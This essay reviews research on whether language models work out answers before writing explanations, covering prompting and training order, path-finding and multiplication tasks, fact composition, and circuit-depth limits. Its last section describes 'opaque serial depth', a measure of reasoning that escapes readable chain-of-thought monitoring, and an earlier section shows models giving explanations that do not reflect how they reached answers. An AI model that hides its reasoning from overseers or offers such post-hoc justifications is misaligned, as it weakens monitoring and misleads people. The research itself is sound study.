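Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tested 13 models on nine benchmarks, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. One version of the prompt ended with "State the final answer immediately", and the other continued "and justify your answer". Models scored higher with the second version in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark (84.62%), with a mean relative improvement of 15.57%.

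A relative improvement can be large when the starting score is low. On one of the harder mathematics contests, Llama-3.1-8B doubled its score, but only from 1.44% to 2.88%, which fits a rise from 6 correct answers to 12 out of 416. The table shows the mean relative gains alongside the mean gains in percentage points, calculated from the scores of all 13 models.

| Benchmark | Relative gain | Gain in points |
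|---|---|---|
| AMC (three school mathematics contests) | 24.99% | 3.0 |
| HMMT (two harder mathematics contests) | 23.11% | 1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 10.14% | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 4.45% | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks) | 3.16% | 1.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.13% | 0.2 |

Over all 117 combinations, the mean gain is 2.1 points, and half of the gains are below 1.4. Some are much larger. Llama-3.3-70B went from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8, the easiest of the contests, or 24 more correct answers out of 268. Qwen3.5-9B gained 15 points on GPQA.

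The near-zero gain on GSM8K removes most of the apparent conflict with Wei and colleagues, who reported their main comparison on the same benchmark. Without the request for a justification, the models got only 11% to 61% of the problems right, so they had plenty of room to improve, although Sin and colleagues suggest that the models already answered these problems well and that the short chains of reasoning left little to gain. Each problem also takes a handful of arithmetic steps, which is about the number at which working out the answer without writing the steps down should be possible but not trivial. If asking for a justification made models derive answers better, GSM8K would be a natural place to see it.

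### Is it the explanation or the wording?

To see whether the content of the request mattered, Sin and colleagues also asked three of the models to follow the answer with a summary or a statement of confidence. Their comparison omits the models' scores without any such request, but these can be calculated from their other results. The table shows the three models' average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Answer only | Summary | Confidence | Justification |
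|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.71% | 32.59% | 34.53% | 35.88% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.61% | 43.54% | 44.40% | 45.26% |
| GSM8K | 20.77% | 20.24% | 21.05% | 21.76% |

Asking for a justification produced the largest gain on all three benchmarks. The paper concludes that having to justify an answer shapes how the model computes it, citing the work on pre-caching in support. But on MMLU-Pro, asking for a summary, which requires no reasons, produced more than half of the gain, and most of the gain came from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The confidence prompt also asked for "a brief explanation", so it was partly a request for a justification. Many of the differences are only about a point.

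The wording could also affect the answer without any pre-caching. In a model's training text, questions that ask for a justification probably come from exams and textbooks more often than other questions do, and the answers there are more likely to be correct. A request for a justification may then work like a statement at the start of a chess record that White wins, by making the model predict a more careful writer. A better control would ask for care or expertise without asking for an explanation, and would phrase each request in several ways.

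The prompts may differ in a second way. An appendix to *Post-Reasoning* gives the wording quoted above, but the version in the main text also tells the model to write its answer in the form "Answer: [X]". With that version, a model would write a few extra tokens before its answer and get a few extra forward passes. This would fit the reported timings, in which Llama-3.3-70B reached the end of its answer about 0.07 seconds later with the request, long enough to write three tokens. However, the reported token counts put the difference at less than half a token across all the models. Extra tokens alone may not help much anyway. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots before answering, the models did about as well as they did without the dots.

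When reasoning mode is turned on, the wording of the prompt can make a large difference. Qwen3-8B scored 23.51% on AMC 8 when told to state the answer immediately, and 91.79% when told to justify it as well. With the shorter prompt, it left its reasoning section empty on 78% of the problems. Three commercial models set to a low level of reasoning also did better when asked for a justification, in all 27 combinations and by 4.26 points on average. With reasoning turned off, the same models gained 2.3 points. The request may simply have led the models to reason for longer before they answered.

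This can't be the explanation when reasoning is turned off, because the answer came after about ten tokens in both versions. But the request can still affect a model in ways unrelated to planning an explanation.

### Training on the explanation

Training gives the explanation a more direct way to affect the answer. In *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a large model, GPT-3.5, wrote explanations to train two small models, GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, each with under a billion parameters. The training text for each question contained the answer alone, the explanation followed by the answer, or the answer followed by the explanation. The table shows average accuracy over the twelve reasoning tasks.

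| Training text | GPT-2 Large | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 34.4% | 38.1% |
| Explanation, then answer | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 36.2% | 37.9% |

GPT-2 and T5 both did much better when they learned to give the answer before the explanation than when they learned the reverse order. But compared with training on answers alone, adding explanations after the answers gained GPT-2 only 1.8 points and T5 nothing. Most of the advantage of answering first therefore came from avoiding the harm of explaining first. On a set of common-sense questions, GPT-2 scored 52.66% after training on answers alone, but only 34.97% after learning to explain first. Models this small often write faulty explanations and then give the answers those explanations lead to.

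Chen and colleagues also propose that an explanation placed after the answer acts as an "error amplifier". They argue that when the model gets an answer wrong, it explains the wrong answer, so its explanation drifts further from the correct one, and the higher loss makes training focus on the hard questions. As evidence, they show that the gap in loss between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong widened when the answer came first and stayed small when the explanation came first.

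This account conflicts with teacher forcing. During training, the model predicts each explanation after reading the correct answer, so it never has to explain a wrong answer of its own. At least part of the gap has a simpler cause. When the answer comes first, the loss on it is high if the model gets the question wrong. When the correct explanation comes first, it usually reveals the answer, so the loss on the answer is low even for questions the model could not have answered alone.

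Somin Wadhwa, Silvio Amir and Byron Wallace (2024) found a clearer benefit in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. Their small models also did consistently better when the explanation came after the answer than when it came before. The models still improved when the words of the explanations were scrambled, and a few key words from each explanation helped about as much as the whole text.

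### Removing the loss on the answer

In both distillation studies, the loss included the answer. Sin and colleagues tested whether training on the explanation alone can improve answers. They had ten open models each write justifications for the correct answers to about 3,500 mathematics problems. They then trained each model to predict its own justifications from the question and answer, with no loss on the answer.

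The tuned models beat the original models' direct answers in 82 of 90 combinations. Much of this advantage came from the request for a justification, which the original models could use without tuning. When both were asked for a justification, the tuned models were ahead in 66 of the 90 combinations, by 0.8 points on average.

A smaller experiment casts doubt on even this gain. Sin and colleagues tuned three of the models with and without a loss on the answer, repeated each run with three random seeds, and tested them on three benchmarks. Accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher without that loss in all nine cases. They take this to mean that models don't need direct training on answers to improve.

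But the untuned models, given the same request, are a better baseline. If the tests were otherwise the same, tuning on the justification alone improved on them by an average of 0.1 points across the nine cases. Tuning on both the answer and the justification made them worse in every case, by 0.7 to 4.3 points. So leaving out the loss on the answer mostly avoided damage, and the justifications did little to improve the answers.

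Ordinary next-token prediction includes the loss on the answer, so the version that made the models worse is the closer match to it. That version is still a poor stand-in for a language model's original training, because it used only a few thousand problems and started from models that were already trained. Many of the problems may also have been too hard for the models to answer directly, and training on the answers could then have taught them to guess.

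### Driving, robots and pictures

The best evidence that training on later explanations helps comes from models that act on what they see. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose directions from driving footage. It scored 73.49 out of 100 when it learned only the decisions, 72.14 when it learned to explain before deciding, and 74.50 when it learned to decide before explaining. The standard deviation was about 0.1, so the one-point gain over decisions alone is small but probably real.

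A robot model gained more, completing 62.0% of its tasks without explanations, 67.1% when it explained first and 69.2% when it acted first. The 62.0% figure comes from another team's work, so other differences in training could account for part of the gain over it.

These models may have become better at recognising what is in a picture rather than at reasoning. A driving decision such as "turn left" carries much less information about the picture than its explanation, which usually mentions the lanes, signs or vehicles that matter. Training on the explanation therefore teaches the network to recognise them. The network could then use this improved recognition to make the decision, with no more steps of reasoning than before.

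Lin and colleagues also show how strongly a model can depend on an explanation that comes first. They replaced the explain-first driving model's reasoning with a fixed passage that didn't match the scene, and its score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they reversed only the directions in the model's own reasoning, it fell to 16.80. Mistakes in the explanation can't lower the score this way when the decision comes first.

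To separate the effects of the order used in training and the order used in testing, they trained another model on an equal mixture of both orders. It scored 74.04 when it decided first and 71.71 when it explained first. Both tests used the same weights, so the difference came from what the model wrote before deciding. Two general video models, with no additional training, also did better on three benchmarks when they answered first.

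Sin and colleagues cite two vision papers from 2025 that found the opposite of the one-point gain. In *To Think or Not to Think* and *Aux-Think*, models fine-tuned to answer first and explain afterwards did worse than models trained with no reasoning. An explanation after the answer can compete with the answer for the network's capacity, and when the explanation is long, most of the training loss comes from its wording.

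A third vision study, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026), trained two models on the same explanations, placed either before or after the answer. In one task, the models judged whether a sentence agreed with a picture, contradicted it or did neither. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.2 out of 100 on contradictions when it explained first but only 52.1 when it answered first. After training, it scored 87.4 when it explained first and 88.4 when it answered first.

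Both models ended up slightly better in the answer-first order on all three kinds of sentence. This shows that a model can learn to answer directly where it previously reached the answer only after writing an explanation. But the study included no model trained on answers alone, and that training might have closed the gap just as well.

### What could produce the gains

At least four things could explain why an answer improves when an explanation follows it. The model may avoid mistakes in written reasoning, give its answer in a clearer format, make better use of what it knows, or work out more of the answer internally. Only the last would support the claim that conclusion-first text trains models to reason internally.

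Comparing answer-first models with models that never write reasoning can rule out the first possibility. In this comparison, GPT-2 and T5 lost most of their advantage, while the driving model kept a small one.

It is also fairly easy to check whether answers follow the required format. In *Post-Reasoning*, a program could read at least 99.6% of the answers, so unreadable answers can't explain the gains. In the picture tasks, Liang and colleagues found that models broke the required format much more often when they explained first. This may account for some of the advantage of answering first in their experiments, and perhaps in others.

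Knowledge is harder to separate from derivation. Scrambling an explanation destroys its steps but keeps the words that connect the question with the answer. The models of Wadhwa and colleagues still improved with scrambled explanations, so they were probably learning which ideas go with which answers. For example, a network that has learned to connect pears with low density can more easily answer whether a pear sinks in water. The network may well combine this knowledge with other facts, but it doesn't have to learn a multi-step derivation from the explanation.

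If models learned better reasoning from the explanations, a stronger model's explanations should help the most. Sin and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Small, which scored 40.22% on GPQA before tuning. Tuning on its own explanations raised this to 45.17%, but tuning on a stronger model's explanations lowered it to 36.40%. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text in its own style. Yet when Mistral-Small was tuned on the stronger model's explanations rewritten in its own words, it still scored only 38.43%. These differences appeared in one model on one benchmark, and on a set of mathematics problems the three versions differed by only about a point.

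Experimenters can also train a model to produce answers and explanations in separate texts, using a label to indicate which to write. In *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of methods for training models on written reasoning, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note that this often makes training more stable but leads to more explanations that don't match the answers. The loss on the explanation can still change the shared weights and the way the network reads the question. But the network can't learn to prepare the explanation while it processes the answer, because the two are in different texts.

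Chen and colleagues reported results for one such method on four of their tasks. GPT-2 averaged 32.8% when the answer and explanation were in separate texts and 33.6% when the explanation followed the answer. T5 averaged 35.7% and 35.9%, respectively. Putting the explanation directly after the answer thus seems to matter little, and the small models could get most of any benefit from learning explanations wherever they appeared.

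A more decisive test of silent derivation could use newly generated problems like the Tuesday question, with different numbers and more or fewer steps. Memorized answers would not help, and guessing would succeed only at a known rate. If training on later explanations improves derivation, models trained on answers followed by explanations should solve more of the multi-step problems than models trained on the same answers alone.

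Experimenters could then test whether pre-caching was responsible by preventing the loss on the explanation from changing the computation at earlier positions, as Wu and colleagues did. They could also look inside the network for intermediate results. If they can read the number fourteen from its activity at the question mark, before the answer, the network has done part of the division by then.

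### An explanation written to fit the answer

A model can give the right answer and a sound explanation without having used that reasoning to reach the answer. Liang and colleagues showed LLaVA a picture of orange vehicles at an airport and asked what they were for. After training, the model correctly chose "air traffic" but then explained that the vehicles were shuttles that carried passengers. That explanation matches a different option, so the model did not use it to reach its answer.

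One proposal is that if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, the model's answer should stay much the same whether the explanation comes first or second. But agreement between the two orders is weak evidence, because a model can ignore its explanation in both. In one test, the untrained LLaVA had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption. When the second picture was correct, LLaVA gave the same answer 98.7% of the time whether it answered or explained first, but was right only 0.8% of the time, because it almost always chose the first picture regardless of what it wrote.

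Training a model on explanations that follow the answer doesn't require them to match the model's own reasoning, because the loss only rewards the model for predicting an explanation that fits the question and the answer before it. The explanations in these experiments were often also produced to fit a given answer. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 the correct answer and asked it to explain why it was correct, and Sin and colleagues had each model justify an answer it had been given.

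A model trained like this can also justify a wrong answer. The answer-first GPT-2 wrongly answered that Nicole Kidman would not suit the role of Psylocke, a female comic-book character, and gave as its reason that Psylocke was male.

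## When training on bare answers teaches the method

When an answer is hard to predict, a network trained on it may learn the derivation, learn a shortcut that lowers the loss only partway, or stop improving while the loss is still high. A small network trained only on sums learned the derivation for three-digit addition, including how to carry across two columns. On some puzzles that a child could solve, networks learn only a shortcut or stop improving at a high loss.

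### Finding a path

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle of this kind, now known as the path-star task. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start node, and each node has a random number from 0 to 99. The text lists the links between nodes in shuffled order, names the start and the goal (the last node of one arm), and then gives the path between them. Here is a small example, with the hard number in bold:

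> 61→28, 12→40, 16→54, 12→5, 7→33, 90→16, 40→7, 12→90, 5→61. From 12 to 28: 12, **5**, 61, 28.

Three links lead out of the start, 12, to 40, 5 and 90. The easiest way to choose between them is to work backwards from the goal, 28. The link into 28 comes from 61, and the link into 61 comes from 5. The rest of the path shows why 5 is right, but the network has to predict 5 before it can read the rest.

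If the network has learned only that some number comes next, its loss on the 5 is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. It can cut this to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, without any planning by learning to name one of the nodes next to the start. To remove the rest, it has to trace the path.

Once the 5 is in the text, the network can find the one link that starts at 5 and copy the number at its other end. Teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous node, so this one-step rule predicts every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

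They argue that the cheat also removes the signal that could have taught the network to plan. The later nodes are the intermediate results of the backward trace, so learning to predict them from the question alone would help the network find the 5. But once the network can predict them by copying, their loss is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing more from them and only the loss on the first node remains.

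Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by training networks on 200,000 graphs and evaluating them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model already trained on text. Arm lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Guessing | Usual training | First node only | Path reversed | No teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
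| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The usual training left the model at chance. Two smaller networks trained from scratch did no better, including one with the Mamba design, which does not use attention. The networks had learned the cheat. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put them on a randomly chosen arm, they followed it to the end more than 95% of the time, except on the graphs with 20 arms.

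When the path is written in reverse, the model can find each node with a single lookup, because each node has only one link leading into it. Reversing the digits of a sum helps in the same way, but much less.

For bare answers, the most important column is the one where the model was trained to predict only the first node. The model still guessed, even though there were no later nodes to copy. Copying therefore does no harm beyond making the rest of the path as useless for learning the first node as if the text had left it out.

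In the last column, the model had to predict the whole path while reading dummy tokens in place of the earlier nodes, so it could no longer copy. It learned to solve the puzzle on three of the five graphs. On the graphs with five arms, it became accurate on the later nodes sooner than on the first, which suggests that it learned to work backwards from the goal. An explanation that follows a conclusion can thus teach a network to derive the conclusion, provided the network can't use the conclusion to predict the explanation, as it can in ordinary next-token prediction.

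Milder changes to the training also work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained networks to predict two tokens at a time and found that they reasoned backwards from the goal. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary training did poorly on every graph. On the largest graph, which had five arms of length five, predicting four tokens at a time also failed. Only a network that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy there.

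Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects stories, where a writer has to plan the resolution before writing the conflict that leads to it. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### How far ahead a network can learn to look

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) repeated the experiment with ten times as many graphs and 11 runs of each version. Training failed in every run on the original task but always succeeded with the path reversed. Predicting the first node alone also failed every time.

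Frydenlund then changed how the text presented the graph. When it kept each arm's links together and in order, and named the start and goal before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. He rightly concludes that the failure is partly due to how the text represents the graph, but the success is weak evidence of planning. With the arms intact, the first node always comes the same number of tokens before the goal, so a network can find the goal in the list and copy the token at that fixed distance. When the links were shuffled, naming the goal first did not help.

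Training on bare answers can work, however, when the arms are short. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained networks to give only the first node. A small eight-layer network learned the task from scratch when each arm had three nodes beyond the start, as in the example above, but failed at four. The shortest arms in the two earlier studies had four, so those studies began just past the point where learning stops.

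Much larger models got only a little further. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned them, Qwen 2.5-7B reached a depth of three nodes, and Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. A model counted as reaching a depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one number of arms. They could test GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, only with examples in the prompt, and it reached seven.

The training curves show all three outcomes. The networks first learned the shortcut of naming any node next to the start. On short arms, they then went from guessing to perfect accuracy. On longer arms, they memorised the training graphs but still guessed on new ones. With ten arms, the small network failed to learn even the shortcut, while the larger models learned it.

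The networks that succeeded seem to have learned the derivation. In the small network, on graphs with three or more arms, attention concentrated on the links of the correct path and moved from the goal towards the start over successive layers. The larger models' mistakes also suggest this. When Xu and colleagues tested these models on longer arms than those in training, the models often named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the start, as if they had run out of steps. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors.

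Models trained on shorter arms could still beat guessing on arms with eight nodes beyond the start, but models trained directly on arms with six, seven or eight such nodes never did. A forward pass could therefore carry out the derivation, but training on the harder problems did not teach the models to do it.

### Multiplying without writing the steps

Multiplication shows the same gap between what a network can do and what bare answers teach it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber first trained GPT-2 Small to write out the steps of a multiplication before the answer. They then internalised this chain of thought by removing the steps from the training text a few at a time, continuing to train after each removal, until only the question and answer were left. The network could then multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without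 writing out any steps. Training on only questions and answers from the start did not get it past four-digit numbers.

Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside networks that multiply two four-digit numbers. To see what makes this hard, write *a* and *b* for the two numbers, with their digits counted from the units, starting at zero. Column *k* of the product has the running total

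$$t_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{t_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

and the product's digit in that column is the last digit of *t*. The units digit depends on one product of two digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten, four in its own column and six that reach it through the carry.

The network that had internalised its steps computed products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text, then looked them up to work out later digits. The network trained only on answers never developed these long-range connections. It learned the digits at both ends of the product but not the middle ones, and got fewer than 1% of products entirely right. When Bai and colleagues added a second loss that made the network predict the running totals, it learned to multiply with 99% accuracy without writing out any steps.

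The failure depends on the set-up. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on answers alone, and it learned to multiply five-digit numbers when the products were written with the units digit first. Its training set included shorter numbers, which may have helped it learn to multiply the longer ones.

### Combining two facts

Readers of ordinary text often have to combine facts, but they seldom have to multiply nine-digit numbers. To answer "Who is the mother of Ana's teacher?", a model has to recall that Ana's teacher is Ben, and then that Ben's mother is Carla. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups internally.

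Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained 12-layer networks from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. Each network saw every individual fact, but it saw questions that combine facts for only 900 of the entities. Some networks learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write the steps first. The table shows their accuracy on the 100 held-out entities.

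| Task | Answer only | Steps, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four | 4% | 83% |
| Follow two relations, as with Ana's teacher's mother | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

All the networks got every question right for the 900 entities whose combined questions they had trained on. The network that had to follow two relations without writing the steps had learned every fact it needed for the other 100 entities, but it got none of their combined questions right.

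Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. Their networks learned to combine pairs of facts they had never seen together, but only after training continued long after they had memorised the training set. This kind of sudden, late improvement on new examples is called grokking. The networks learned sooner when the training text had more two-step questions for each single fact, while the total amount of text mattered much less.

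But even these networks failed when a fact had never been part of any two-step question. Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. If the fact about Ben's mother appears only on its own, training doesn't push the network to store it in the upper layers, so the network can't use that fact as the second step. Comparing two entities doesn't cause this problem, because the network can look up both facts at the same time in the same layers.

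The networks trained on bare answers therefore learned to derive the answer, but only from facts that had already served in the same role during training. When the steps are written out, each lookup is an ordinary one-fact question with its own forward pass, and the networks that Pengmei and colleagues trained this way generalised within 3,000 of a possible 200,000 training steps.

Written steps don't solve every problem, though. When the network had to find the entity that meets two conditions, it wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time on held-out entities but almost never gave the right answer. Each condition produces a list of candidates, and finding the one entity on both lists remained too hard.

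### A shortcut that is harder than the method

The shortcuts so far have been crude, such as naming any node next to the start. Finzi and colleagues found evidence of one that takes more learning than the method it replaces. They used rule 54, another cellular automaton, in which a cell flips whenever at least one of its neighbours is on:

$$c' = c \oplus (l \lor r)$$

Networks had to predict the row 64 steps later. Some had to give the final row directly. Others first wrote out every fourth row, which let them apply the rule four steps at a time.

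Simulating all the steps with a row of 64 cells means updating 4,096 cells. But rule 54 produces patterns that keep their shape as they move along the row, and that collide in regular ways. A network that recognises these patterns in the first row can predict roughly where they will end up without working out the rows in between.

Finzi and colleagues compared the networks on the sum of their estimated program length and their loss. With little computation, the networks that gave the final row directly did better. As computation increased, they gradually improved and their epiplexity rose, meaning that they were learning more structure. Past a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly overtook them, with much lower epiplexity, probably because they had found the simple rule.

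If this interpretation is right, having to give the conclusion directly taught the networks a large catalogue of patterns and collisions, but not the method, which is a rule that fits on one line. However, the evidence comes from losses and program lengths, and Finzi and colleagues did not check whether the networks represent the patterns.

Such a catalogue helps only if the data contains patterns to learn, which may be why networks failed on long runs of the more chaotic rule 30.

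Writing out 16 rows, counting the final one, helped, but writing out two, four or eight was no better than giving the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that with fewer rows, each jump was still so long that the small reduction in difficulty did not make up for the additional text.

### What makes a network learn the derivation

The biggest difference between addition and path-finding is whether a half-learned method lowers the loss. In addition, each further column that a network checks for a carry lowers the loss, so gradient descent can find the improvements one at a time. On the path-star task, a network that traces the path back from the goal but stops one node short predicts the first node no better than chance.

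Bachmann and Nagarajan use this to argue that learning from the first node alone can take exponential time. Suppose a network needs three lookups and could use any of ten operations for each. There are 1,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss below that of guessing. With six lookups, there are a million. The argument assumes the network has to search for each operation separately. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a network biased toward repeating the same operation would have only ten possibilities to try, however long the path.

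Easier problems of the same kind can provide the missing partial credit. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues, who mixed short and long searches in the training data. Even small networks trained from scratch then learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in a single forward pass. Xu and colleagues trained their own networks on one depth at a time, which ruled out this kind of help. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard questions on the same subject, so bare answers may be more useful than the path-star results suggest.

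Written steps help even more. When Xu and colleagues let a model write out the backward trace, it learned to look 20 steps ahead after only 20 training updates. They also tried internalising the steps, as Deng and colleagues had done for multiplication, and the small network then solved graphs with two arms and six nodes beyond the start, twice the depth it had learned from answers alone.

More data helps a network that already has something to build on, as it did in addition with reversed digits. But on the path-star task, Frydenlund got no better results with two million graphs than Bachmann and Nagarajan did with 200,000, and more data did not overcome the limit in the open models Xu and colleagues trained. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation, since the failure persists even with enough data.

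Varying the training examples in the right way can help more than adding more of them. Frydenlund paired each training graph with a copy that had a different goal, so that the first node of the path changed while the links stayed the same. In the version with intact arms and the question at the end, this raised the share of successful runs from 36% to 91% with three arms and from 9% to 91% with four. With shuffled links, the networks still failed, but those trained on graphs with three or more arms no longer memorised them. Networks that combine facts need training examples that use each fact in different roles. A network trained on a thousand two-step questions about other people still can't use the fact of who Ben's mother is as a second step if that fact appeared in training only on its own.

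## How much can be worked out before the first word of an answer

When a text states its conclusion first, a network can use a derivation to predict that conclusion only if the whole derivation fits into the computation that comes before the answer. Each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. It limits the number of steps the network can do in parallel much less.

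### Steps in a row and steps side by side

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested language models on computer-generated expressions like this one, where // means dividing and rounding down:

> (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The innermost product, −35 × 23, is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901. The first bracket is 133, and 133 − (−1,901) is 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each step after the first depends on the result of the one before. Only the first bracket can be worked out in parallel with them.

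Some tasks that seem to need a long chain of steps can be done in a few parallel rounds. Adding eight numbers on paper takes seven additions, one after another. A network can instead add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, and then add the last two sums. This takes three rounds, and adding a thousand numbers this way takes only ten.

Much of this parallel work can happen at earlier tokens, because the network runs all its layers at every token of the question. At the twentieth layer, the last token can use what the first nineteen layers computed at every earlier token, but nothing from the twentieth layer or above. A longer question gives the network more tokens at which to compute, but the longest chain of sequential steps is still limited by the number of layers. Writing out steps removes this limit because the network feeds each token it produces back into its first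 layer.

### What the theory rules out

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a formal version of this limit by comparing networks with circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates that pass signals from inputs to outputs. They showed that if a network has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers have limited precision, a circuit of fixed depth can compute whatever the network computes in one pass, however long the input. Each gate may take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on.

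In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, showed that a network with a fixed number of layers, if it writes out enough steps, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer finishes in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Multiplication fits into a shallow circuit, which can multiply every pair of digits at once and then add up the results in a few rounds, as with the thousand numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives planning in a Markov decision process as an example that probably doesn't fit. In this kind of problem, someone chooses an action at each stage, chance partly decides what happens next, and the best first action depends on everything that could follow. Under some widely believed conjectures, a circuit of reasonable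 size can't find the best plan if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit. They don't establish how large a problem must be before a particular network has too few layers to solve it, so they don't rule out a network working out the day of the week 100 days after a Tuesday before the first word of its answer. They also concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, which training may never find, as the path-finding puzzles showed.

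### Measuring the longest chain

To put a number on real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. An ordinary language model produces a readable token after each forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass. For a function *f* that the network computes,

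$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \text{length}(P)$$

where *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*, and *P* is a path through it from an input to an output. Each gate does one operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, or applies a function to a single number.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and sets negative results to zero, which takes two levels. The second takes one level to multiply, two to add the four products, and one to set negative results to zero, for a total of four. The output takes one level to multiply and two to add, for a total of three. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

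Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can process.

| Model | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The number of levels hardly depends on the length of the text. For the smallest model, it is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight levels.

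The figures are upper bounds because Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the levels in the circuit formed by the network's own operations, and another circuit for the same calculation may be much shallower. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit, but finding that circuit is probably intractable.

Even the exact depth would not equal the number of reasoning steps, because most of the levels go into adding up long lists of products, which the network does several times in every layer. The small path-finding network in the previous section had eight layers and learned to trace three links. Nobody has worked out a general rule for how many layers a reasoning step takes, but a step that a person would recognise, such as recalling one fact or following one link, seems to take at least one layer and often several.

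Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a different version, which first appeared in September 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several operations often fit into one gate. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure for the same network. For a standard model with *L* layers, *d* numbers in each token's internal representation and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

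$$\text{depth} \approx L \left( 4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17 \right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, *d* is 1,152 and *S* is 32,768, so each layer contributes 44 + 15 + 17 = 76 levels and the total is 1,976.

The larger change is that Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them from human-readable material and nobody has since changed its design or training to make them carry another kind of data. The tokens still count as readable after ordinary later training, even if the model's chain of thought becomes hard to follow. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before they train a model.

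By this measure, the depth of open models has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it would double only every three to four years if current trends in computing power continue. The highest figures need interpreting. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 levels come from repeatedly rescaling 16 numbers, a procedure that involves nothing the network has learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

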